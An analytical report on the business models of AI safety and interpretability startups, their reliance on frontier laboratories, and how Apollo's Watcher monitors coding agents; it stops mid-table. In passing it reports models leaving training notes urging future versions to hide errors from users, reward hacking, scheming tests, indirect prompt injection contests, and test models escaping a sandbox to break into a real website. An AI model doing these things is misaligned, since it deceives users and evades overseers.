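# How AI safety and interpretability startups can earn revenue without frontier model training

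## The firms, their customers and what independence from frontier training means

AI safety startups sell research, software or testing meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some specialise in interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Their best-known customers are frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. A frontier contract is paid work for one of these laboratories on a model it is training or preparing to release.

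Only a handful of laboratories train frontier models, but there are many deployers, organisations that use AI models in their work or products without training frontier models. It is hard to tell from public figures whether a safety firm can support itself by selling to deployers, research institutes and other outside customers, because the firms mostly announce funding (money investors pay for shares) and valuations (the price those shares imply for the whole company) rather than revenue.

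### Three firms

Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability, raised its first $7 million in August 2024 to build tools that let developers understand, edit and debug AI models from the inside. It announced $50 million more in April 2025, in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, and $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. It raised $207 million in total over about a year and a half. Goodfire gave no revenue figure with either later round, but it named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners.

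Apollo Research started out in evaluation, testing what AI models can do and are inclined to do. It specialises in studying scheming, the possibility that a model covertly works against the people who built it. Since 2026 it has also been turning this research into Watcher, a monitoring product for companies that use AI to write code.

Gray Swan defends AI systems against people who try to trick or hijack them. It grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University and raised $40 million in May 2026. In the company's announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Sam Link (2026) counted more than 20 customers "across frontier labs and global enterprises" and 11 recent system cards that cite Gray Swan. System cards are the documents in which a laboratory describes its tests of a new model. One of Gray Swan's products automatically attacks a customer's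 AI system to find weaknesses, and another blocks dangerous behaviour while the system runs. Both draw on an ongoing contest in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. Gray Swan does not say how many of its customers are laboratories, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its income depends on them.

Much work of this kind began on donations, and part of it has since moved to venture capital. Apollo Research (2026) gave up non-profit status in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It argued that a non-profit would struggle to serve the growing demand, though philanthropy still pays for some of its research. Luthien, a smaller firm that builds products around coding agents, made the same change because its startup accelerator requires a for-profit structure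 and it found grant cycles too slow. Specialist investors have also appeared, and Apollo has received money from one of them, the Safe AI Fund of Geoff Ralston, a former president of the accelerator Y Combinator. METR, an evaluator, remains a non-profit. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, only access to models and free use of them. Firms that want to charge for evaluations therefore have to compete with an evaluator that does not charge.

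### Technical and financial terms

A neural network passes its input through many layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called activations, often thousands for every word. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a concept or behaviour. To build a simple one, a researcher collects transcripts in which a model cheats on a task and others in which it works honestly, records the activations *a* in both sets, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·a + b* is high for cheating and low for honest work. While the model is in use, a program repeatedly calculates this sum, which takes very little computation, and flags any value above a chosen threshold. In September 2026, Goodfire reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* that it had built probes for reward hacking, which is when a model earns its training reward by cheating instead of doing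 the task.

A probe works only with access to a model's activations. A company that rents a model over the internet normally receives only text. The activations are available to whoever runs the model, which means its developer or, if the model is open-weight, anyone with enough computers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so that others can run, inspect and alter it. A safety firm can also use probes on a specialised model, one trained for a single domain such as genomes, medical data or materials, if the owner gives it access to the activations.

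An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code, rather than only answering questions. Runtime monitoring means checking an AI system's behaviour while it is in use, to flag or block actions. A monitor can use probes, or only the text and actions. Either way, buyers will ask about its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a company with 200,000 harmless sessions a year has 2,000 false alarms to investigate.

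Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions currently in force. A firm with thirty customers paying $40,000 a year has $1.2 million in annual recurring revenue, even if half of them signed last week and have paid almost nothing. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product, such as computing and support staff. If those thirty customers cost $300,000 a year to serve, the gross margin is 75%. The firm still has to pay for general research, sales and rent out of what remains, so it can have a high gross margin and lose money for years. A research engagement, a custom project in which the firm's own researchers work on one customer's model, usually has a lower margin because the researchers' salaries are a direct cost.

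Investors in startups mostly get their money back through an exit, meaning the sale of the company or its listing on a stock market. A firm that earns a small, steady profit may therefore disappoint its investors even if its staff are happy. Exits can have little to do with revenue. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, that OpenAI had looked into buying Goodfire at more than four times its February valuation, but no acquisition followed. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its services to several AI developers, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relayed further details from The Information's report.

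### Three ties to a frontier laboratory

A safety firm can depend on a frontier laboratory as its customer, its supplier of model access, or its shareholder. People who call a firm "independent of the labs" often have only one of these kinds of dependence in mind.

METR takes no money for its risk assessments, so the laboratories are not its customers in that work, but it could not do most of it in the same way if they stopped giving it access.

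A startup that trains no frontier models can still be partly owned by a company that does. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's 2025 round, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised the firm's field of research in the announcement. Anthropic invested $1 million, as IT之家 relayed, or 2% of the money raised in that round. A stake that small is unlikely to give Anthropic much control, and OpenAI, a direct rival, still discussed buying Goodfire and invited its researchers in. If a laboratory held a large stake in a supplier, competing laboratories would have to consider what that owner might learn about them. Gray Swan also has an investor that uses its technology, though not a frontier laboratory. Snowflake, which runs a data platform for businesses, has built Gray Swan's runtime protection into its own products, and its venture arm bought shares in the firm.

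The first two ties vary from job to job, as four typical cases show.

| Job | Who would pay | Is a laboratory the customer? | Does a laboratory control access? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting a biology model | Research institute, hospital or drug company | No | No |
| Putting probes on an open-weight model that others trained | Deployer that runs the model | No | Not for the published version |
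| Monitoring a laboratory's coding agent | Deployer that uses the agent | No | Yes |
| Working inside a laboratory | The laboratory, if anyone | Yes, if it pays | Yes |

Biology provides the clearest example of interpretability work that doesn't depend on a frontier laboratory. Goodfire studied a model built by Prima Mente, which trains models on epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work), and reports that this led to a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente owned the model and could give access to anyone it chose, so no frontier laboratory had a say. Goodfire still had a financial tie to one, because Anthropic was among its investors. Goodfire calls Prima Mente a partner and does not say whether either company paid the other.

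Safety firms still depend on the publisher of an open-weight model, though less than on the developer of a closed one. Goodfire's early research, for example, used Llama 3, whose weights Meta had published. A deployer with a copy of such a model can keep running it, and a safety firm can attach probes without asking anyone. But if the publisher keeps the next version closed and the deployer wants to upgrade, the existing probes will not carry over.

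Apollo's Watcher belongs in the third row of the table. *Apollo Update May 2026* describes it as a product that monitors coding agents in real time and lets users track what all their agents are doing. Its buyers deploy agents, so Apollo can sell it without a contract with a frontier laboratory. But many of those agents come from laboratories, and each laboratory decides what its agent records, how much of the model's reasoning customers can see, and whether outside software can interrupt an action. A laboratory can also offer its own monitor. OpenAI already has an automatic reviewer in its coding agent Codex. *Reducing the risk* describes a September 2026 pilot project in which Apollo attacked that reviewer to find its weak points, after a similar pilot with Anthropic. Apollo is therefore helping laboratories improve their own monitors while building one for their customers.

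Work inside a laboratory depends most on frontier training, and work in biology depends least. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would take in assessors from Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, another evaluator. They can get access to partly trained versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The post also quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Such work is a frontier contract if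 the laboratory pays for it, and the laboratory is the only possible source of the material even if it doesn't pay.

A firm could therefore give up every frontier contract and still be exposed to a laboratory's decisions. For a product like Watcher, the exposure might even grow, because the firm may learn about changes to the agent it monitors later than it would if it still worked with the laboratory.

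### Why a customer pays

An organisation outside the laboratories has three reasons to buy a safety product. It wants to avoid a loss it would bear itself, it has to satisfy a rule or a client, or it wants a better model.

For a buyer who only wants to avoid a loss, there is a ceiling on the price:

**highest yearly price = (fall in the yearly chance of an incident) × (cost of the incident to the buyer)**

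Suppose a software company gives its coding agents write access to its main database. Each year there is a 4% chance that an agent wrecks the database, which would cost the company $5 million in repairs and lost sales. A monitor that cut this chance to 1% would be worth at most 0.03 × $5 million = $150,000 a year. If the monitor also raised 2,000 false alarms a year, each taking $25 of staff time to handle, the company would lose $50,000 of that benefit and should pay no more than $100,000 a year.

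The formula assumes a buyer who cares only about average losses. A company that a single accident could bankrupt may pay more, just as people pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss. Uncertainty about the numbers reduces what a seller can charge. Companies have used agents for only a short time, so few can say whether their yearly risk is 4% or 0.4%, and a seller who cannot show the size of the reduction will have trouble charging for it.

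Now suppose the same accident also exposes the records of the company's users and does them $50 million of harm. The monitor then prevents 0.03 × $55 million, or $1.65 million, of expected damage to society a year. If the company pays the users nothing, its own loss is still $5 million, and the most it would pay for the monitor, before accounting for false alarms, is still $150,000 a year. If a court or a statute makes it pay $20 million of the users' loss, its cost per accident rises to $25 million and that ceiling rises to $750,000. Harm to outsiders raises what the buyer will pay only to the extent that liability, a fine or lost customers make it a cost to the buyer.

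Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If an accident does $10 billion of damage, a company worth $30 million loses only about $30 million. This is a particular problem for safety startups, because many of their founders worry most about catastrophes, where nearly all of the harm falls on outsiders and no defendant could cover it. Reducing that risk is almost worthless as a selling point, however large the risk is.

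A buyer who has to meet a rule or a client's demand values a test differently. If a bank will not sign a $2 million contract with a supplier until the supplier's AI product has passed an outside test, the test is worth up to the profit on that contract, even if the supplier thinks there is no risk. The actual price tends to be much lower, because the supplier will look for the cheapest test that the bank accepts. Software security already works like this. Many American companies ask their suppliers for a report under SOC 2, an auditing standard for the handling of data, and Goodfire announced that it had obtained one in May 2026. Similar rules for AI can lead companies to pay for reducing harm to outsiders, provided that the rules are written with those outsiders in mind.

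Customers may also pay for interpretability because they want a better model, even if they aren't worried about accidents. Goodfire says it used interpretability in training to halve the rate at which a language model makes things up, and a company with a customer-service product might pay for that as it would for any other improvement. A drug company might pay to find out what a biology model has learned that its own scientists don't know. The most these customers would pay is the extra profit or the research cost saved, which can be large. Such sales may do little for safety, though, because the customer is buying performance.

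### The argument over for-profit safety work

The best early case for such companies is Eric Ho's *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, written in 2023, before he co-founded Goodfire. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and left it that year because he was worried about catastrophic risk from AI. He argued that venture capital lets an organisation grow much faster than donations do, and that companies attract people who would not join a charity. He listed products that deployers might buy: test software, red-teaming (hired attacks on a customer's own model), audits, monitoring, and interpretability software, for which he thought it was still quite early. He expected spending on risk and compliance to grow along with spending on AI. He thought the laboratories were a small market, but that each customer could be worth a lot.

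Ho granted that any venture-backed company has a relatively low chance of success. He also expected many startups to begin with short-term safety problems and gradually move to long-term ones. That move is the weak point of the plan, because customers who pay for the short-term product have no particular reason to pay for the long-term work.

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston makes the argument from an investor's side. He writes that safety has to become profitable because philanthropy and regulation alone won't bring it to the necessary scale. His example is cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that made the internet economy possible instead of slowing it down. Ralston has money in AI safety firms, so his optimism is to be expected. The comparison is good but limited. Companies buy protection against break-ins because they bear much of the damage themselves,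 so the comparison fails where AI harms other people. Ralston more or less concedes this when he lists existential threats from misaligned systems among the dangers that are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions.

Revenue also tests whether anybody wants the work. A research group on grants can spend years on a tool that no developer would use, while a company that did the same would run out of money. The test is crude because it measures what buyers want, and by the arithmetic above, they want too little protection for outsiders.

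Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, then still a non-profit, raised the most serious objection in a reply to Ho's post. He thought profitable safety work was possible but hard, because the pressures towards profit are much more tangible than those towards safety. In his first example, an organisation builds a product only to subsidise its research, then moves its best people to the product because the company's survival depends on it. In his second, an organisation sets out to evaluate the most advanced models, finds that only a few laboratories build them, and gradually turns to the many customers with ordinary systems who would pay well for tests of their own applications. He added that each step is easy to justify at the time, and that some investors and employees will have joined only for the product.

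In the second example, a safety firm loses its purpose by looking for income outside the laboratories, which should concern anyone seeking such income. Another commenter replied that Hobbhahn's points all amounted to saying that people could do better alignment work if they didn't have to worry about profit, which is true only for those with another source of money, which most people don't have.

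When Apollo Research later took venture capital, it kept its product team separate from research and said it would first serve companies at the frontier of building or using agents. It also reserved one of its three board seats, and a second for when the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. This goes further than the law requires of a public benefit corporation, whose directors need only weigh the mission against profit. So far, the pull that Hobbhahn described has not visibly prevailed. Late in 2026, Apollo was shifting its outside work on monitors towards embedded evaluations in the laboratories, which are among the least product-like things it does. But it has been a for-profit company for less than a year and has not yet had to choose between payroll and research in a bad year.

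Others in the field doubt that there is a wide choice of companies. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* found few areas outside cybersecurity and evaluations that combine a big enough market with important safety work. One reply claimed that every company started by safety-minded people had done net harm. Its writer later limited the claim to companies that build general frontier models, and thought firms with a narrow focus and almost no chance of speeding up the technology were probably good for the world. Another reader asked who buys from a safety startup and why, or, if the plan is to sell the company to a big laboratory, when and at what price. The original piece was written by a founder whose own project, Coordinal Research, works on automating safety research and had spent the previous two months moving towards becoming a non-profit.

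## What frontier laboratories pay for, and the risks of relying on them

Frontier laboratories pay outside safety firms to test models before release, to attack their defences and, more recently, to analyse models still in training. A firm that wants to operate without frontier contracts has to replace this income, so its size and likely duration matter.

### What the laboratories use

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how pre-release testing works. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive an early version of the model. OpenAI sometimes reduces the model's safeguards for them, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. Some testers can also read the model's reasoning, which helps them notice when it is underperforming on purpose. Each team applies its own methods to a particular risk. Apollo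 Research's *Scheming research* lists one such job from July 2026, in which Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

Irregular, an Israeli firm founded in 2023, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In an exercise called capture the flag, it builds a simulated computer network, hides a piece of information there and tells the model to break in and find it. A model that succeeds could probably help a human attacker too. The laboratory can then strengthen its safeguards before release.

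Gray Swan runs contests in which people attack AI models. It opened its largest in October 2026, on indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or forum post so that an agent reads and obeys them during a task. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan also runs private contests for laboratories, sometimes on models without guardrails, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. The prizes go to the contestants, and Kahn does not say how much Gray Swan earns from organising either kind of contest.

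Analysis during training is the newest of these services. A laboratory saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare them to find out when a bad behaviour appeared and whether the training rewarded it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. A test of the finished model might miss such a habit, or detect it without revealing where it came from.

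### What the suppliers have disclosed

Irregular (2025) announced "millions in annual revenue" when it raised $80 million in September 2025. That probably means less than $10 million, since a company with more would have said so. Globes' *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם* estimated that the round valued Irregular at about $450 million, which would be at least 45 times its annual revenue if revenue was below $10 million. A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that the company had 50 employees and was raising money at more than three times the earlier valuation. The new round had not closed, and the article gave no new revenue figure.

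Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder, told the newspaper that work with the major laboratories had expanded over the past year and that Google and OpenAI had become clients. But Irregular had already named OpenAI as a partner in 2025. Either Nevo was being imprecise, or a "partner" in such announcements isn't always a paying client.

Gray Swan disclosed even less about its income, giving no revenue figure when it counted its system cards and customers in May 2026. Kahn's October article names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the laboratories Gray Swan helps, but gives no revenue figure or newer customer count.

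Two other companies that sell to laboratories have much larger reported revenues. Arena, which is unrelated to Gray Swan's contest of the same name, ranks AI models by users' votes and sells detailed results to laboratories and other companies. It says its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*. Alice sells simulated attacks to Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, and protection to other businesses. Its annual recurring revenue was approaching $100 million in August 2026, according to unnamed sources in Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026).

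Arena and Alice are in different businesses from Irregular and Apollo. Arena mainly measures which model people prefer, which a laboratory wants to know whether or not it cares about safety. Alice began by tracking abuse on large internet platforms and may still earn much of its money there. Their figures still suggest that a supplier of AI testing can grow large if it sells something many companies want.

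### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explained that Anthropic cannot veto these findings but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

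OpenAI's November 2026 agreements give each assessor a narrower task. The terms in the table come from press reports and from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length on his blog, thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish | Does OpenAI pay it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted | Yes |
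| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with confidential information redacted | No |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | No |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt.)

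Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports OpenAI's payments without giving amounts, and adds that METR and Transluce might accept computing credits. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and both sides plan a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. Even Apollo's four-month engagement is too short to count as recurring revenue, regardless of how much OpenAI pays.

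The access also falls well short of the "employee-like access" for outside evaluators that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. It may publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

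Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives an outsider the most access, but METR earns no fee from it. METR can afford to refuse payment because donors support it. In August 2026, it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, directly. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, Anthropic justified the direct payment by the urgency of the work and argued that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A startup that hopes to charge for such assessments would therefore compete with a very large consulting firm as well as METR.

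### When one of three contracts ends

Because so few companies train frontier models, a supplier may have only three or four large customers. Suppose a firm has three laboratory contracts worth $2 million a year each. Each contract costs $0.8 million a year in researchers' time and computing, and the firm spends another $3 million a year on its own research, management and rent. If one laboratory leaves, the firm goes from a $0.6 million annual profit to a $0.6 million loss, even if it stops spending the $0.8 million on that contract.

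| $ million a year | Three contracts | Two contracts, team kept | Two contracts, team dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Direct costs | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Other costs | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Profit or loss | +0.6 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

The firm loses a third of its revenue and all of its profit, even if it dismisses the idle team immediately. It would rather keep those researchers, because they could win the next contract, but then it loses $1.4 million a year. To replace the revenue with monitoring subscriptions at $40,000 each, it would need 50 new customers. A firm that earned the same $6 million from 150 such subscribers would lose less than 1% of its revenue if one left.

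If each contract has a 20% chance of ending in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the three ends is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A laboratory that stays can still hurt the firm by asking for a large discount if it understands the firm's accounts. Each contract brings in $1.2 million more than the $0.8 million it costs to serve, so the firm is better off accepting any price above that cost than losing the customer.

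Under the same assumptions, the chance that all three contracts end in a given year is only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But customers of this kind are not independent, because one mistake by the supplier can affect them all.

Irregular made such a mistake in the summer of 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that a configuration error left a supposedly isolated test network connected to the internet. The invented name of a target matched a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Globes reported that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got out of Irregular's test environment. Irregular paused the evaluations, and OpenAI began reviewing how it handles outside testing.

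OpenAI publicly committed to continuing its partnership with Irregular, Anthropic also kept working with the company, and Nevo said that work with the leading laboratories had deepened. Nevo had an incentive to sound confident while his company was raising money, but OpenAI's statement supports him. One likely reason the laboratories stayed is that few other organisations can run advanced cyber tests on unreleased models. As long as that skill stays rare, a contract is safer than the small number of buyers would suggest.

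### What a laboratory can do without its supplier

A laboratory can also do more of the work itself. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them further in-house to see how dangerous someone else could make them. It asked outsiders only to review the method, because few organisations outside the large laboratories had the infrastructure for the experiments. The reviewers did change the final procedure, but reviewing an experiment is less work than running one and presumably pays less.

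In-house competition is most serious for work like Goodfire's. A laboratory employs people who can debug a training run, gives them complete access and can hire more of them. It could also buy the supplier, and IT之家 reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. An assessment meant to reassure the public is harder to replace, since outsiders won't take a laboratory's word about itself. But readers have a reason to doubt an assessment the laboratory pays for, a conflict of interest that paid debugging work doesn't create.

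Contracts limit what a supplier can reuse from a job. OpenAI has published sample clauses from its agreements with outside testers. They treat the supplier's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. The supplier may use it for research and publication, but only non-commercially and with OpenAI's written approval. Terms surely vary, and a large supplier may negotiate better ones. A firm bound by these clauses could use its researchers' experience to build a product for deployers, but probably not the test results.

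Access can also depend on individual employees. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two evaluators investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about helping outsiders.

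### Whether a paid assessor can be independent

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the crudest kind of pressure, but assessors still can't be sure that OpenAI will hire them again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this worry in the CNBC article, asking whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report will lose business. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, fears that evaluators who depend on laboratories for revenue will start approving whatever they see. He has a favoured alternative, since Fathom has promoted a system of government-licensed evaluators.

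If the invented firm above lost one contract because of a report, its $0.6 million profit would become a loss. Even if its managers never softened a report to keep a client, readers couldn't be sure of that. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators exclude anyone who holds its shares or depends on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A small firm that gets a third of its revenue from Anthropic would have trouble meeting those conditions.

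Refusing payment does not make an assessor fully independent either, because the laboratory still has influence through its control over access. METR (2026) disclosed that its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say in who joins many of the November teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but those restrictions appear in the assessors' own announcements.

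An assessor paid by laboratories could reduce the financial part of the problem by also selling to deployers. If laboratory contracts made up only 10% of its revenue, it could publish a damaging report and survive losing them. Sales to deployers would also support its credibility.

### Using laboratory work to win other customers

Laboratory work can help a firm make those sales. A team that has spent months trying to hijack the most capable agents before release knows about attacks that its competitors haven't seen. Link reports that Gray Swan's contests have generated more than a million records of attacks, which the company uses to train its automatic attacker, Shade, and its runtime protection, Cygnal. When laboratories sponsor the prizes, they help pay for data that Gray Swan can use in products for other companies.

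However, the data takes effort to collect. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company has had to work hard to keep its contest community from shrinking.

A reputation for supplying frontier laboratories should also help startups sell to other companies, since most cannot judge an AI security product themselves and may trust one that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Jake Flomenberg of Wing Venture Capital, which co-led Gray Swan's 2026 funding round, says corporate security teams are beginning to hold every AI system they run to the laboratories' standard. He has a financial interest in that claim and gives no sales figures to support it.

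The best evidence is Snowflake's decision to build Gray Swan's runtime protection into its data platform. Snowflake is a large company with its own security staff, and it examined the technology and was willing to offer it to its customers. Gray Swan can now reach businesses that already use Snowflake without persuading each one to install a separate system, which helps a small firm with few salespeople. But Snowflake owns shares in Gray Swan, so its endorsement is partly of its own investment.

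Being available on a platform doesn't guarantee sales. Suppose a platform has 10,000 business customers, charges $20,000 a year for an added protection product and passes 70% of that to the supplier. The supplier receives $2.8 million a year if 2% of the customers buy it, which is more than a single laboratory contract in the example above. If only 0.1% buy it, the supplier receives $140,000, which might not cover the salary of the engineer who maintains the connection. Neither Snowflake nor Gray Swan has announced how many Snowflake customers use the protection, what they pay or how the two firms share the money. It is also unclear whether Gray Swan's laboratory work won the deal, since Snowflake may simply have liked the product.

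## Monitoring AI agents from their text and actions

Apollo Research's Watcher is the best-documented attempt to turn laboratory safety research into a product for deployers. It monitors coding agents using only what they write and do, without access to activations, so a company can use it on a closed model rented from a laboratory.

### How Watcher checks an action

A coding agent works through tool calls, such as reading a file, running a command or uploading code. Watcher intercepts each call before it runs and puts it through up to three checks, as Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* explains:

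1. Fixed rules look for known patterns in the command. Watcher approves an ordinary file read immediately, for example.
2. If no rule applies, a small, cheap language model compares the action with the user's request and the company's policy. It passes anything doubtful on.
3. A stronger, more expensive model makes the final decision.

In Apollo's own traffic, the rules settle 55% of actions. The cheap model checks the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to the strong model. Watcher blocks less than 0.1% of all actions.

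The models score each action from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation). Deleting stray files outside the task scores 4, rewriting the history of a branch that colleagues are using scores 7, and exposing passwords scores 9. By default, Watcher stops any action the strong model scores at 6 or higher, but customers can choose their own threshold. Watcher then either refuses the action and gives the agent a reason, or asks the developer. Apollo uses scores because fixed rules miss the context. For example, installing a software package may be what the task needs, or it may bring in malicious code.

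Other problems show up only over a whole session, such as when an agent says it has finished without checking its work. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide for teams, describes a second set of monitors that periodically review the session in the background. They can use slower and more capable models because nobody is waiting for their results. Watcher also records the session so that staff can read it later.

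Apollo tested the action monitor on 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, made by inserting failures of known severity into real transcripts. Watcher flagged 92.9% of the serious failures (severity 8 to 10) and blocked none of the harmless actions. A cheaper version, Lite, flagged 88.4%. Apollo both built this test and tuned Watcher's models and thresholds to do well on it, so buyers will probably see somewhat worse results with their own agents.

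### What the security team gets

Developers install Watcher on their machines, but the natural buyer is the security team. *Apollo Update May 2026* compares it to two kinds of software that security teams already buy, one for managing the settings on employees' laptops and one for detecting intrusions on them. The team can write one policy for all its coding agents, send it to every machine and lock settings so that developers can't change them. A web dashboard called Analyzer shows which failures are becoming more common and lets staff read the sessions where they occurred. Serious findings can go straight to Slack.

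The locks matter because developers often get around security that slows them down. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypass their organisation's policies on AI code.

A single command installs Watcher and connects it to the agent. In the hosted version, Apollo's cloud stores the sessions and runs the models that grade them. A company that doesn't want its code to leave its own systems can host Watcher itself, but must then supply the servers and pay the model providers directly. Watcher first supported Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* now also lists the command-line version of GitHub's Copilot, and a software kit lets customers connect other agents.

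Apollo launched Watcher in February 2026 with Tailscale, which makes software for private networks. Tailscale's gateway, Aperture, carries a company's traffic to AI models and collects the logs, which Watcher analyses (Apollo Research, *Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). The partnership lets Apollo reach Tailscale's customers, but neither company has said how many of them have adopted Watcher.

At launch, companies had to ask Apollo for early access to Watcher. By August, anyone could install it for free. Larger customers book a call to discuss an enterprise version, which has no published price. Apollo says many organisations have deployed Watcher, but it has not said how many, how many pay, or how much revenue the product earns.

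### The cost of reading what agents do

Most business software costs very little to supply to one more user. A text-based monitor costs more because a language model has to read what the agent does, and model providers charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. The more a customer's agents do, the more the monitor costs to run. For one developer over one month:

**gross margin = 1 − (tokens read × price per token + other direct costs) ÷ subscription price**

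The layered design reduces token costs. If each check reads 10,000 tokens and the strong model costs $2 per million tokens read (the price of two leading models in autumn 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188*), using it to check all of 1,000 actions would cost $20. If the cheap model costs $0.20 per million, then in Apollo's proportions it would read 4.5 million tokens for $0.90 and the strong model would read 0.6 million for $1.20, for a total of $2.10. These figures exclude the cost of the short verdicts that the models write.

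Suppose a developer's agents take 10,000 actions a month. The monitor reads 51 million tokens, which costs $21. If the firm charges $40 for the subscription and spends another $3 on hosting and support, its gross margin is 1 − 24/40, or 40%.

| Monthly figures per developer | Token cost | Other direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $21.00 | $3 | $16.00 | 40% |
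| Token prices halve | $10.50 | $3 | $26.50 | 66% |
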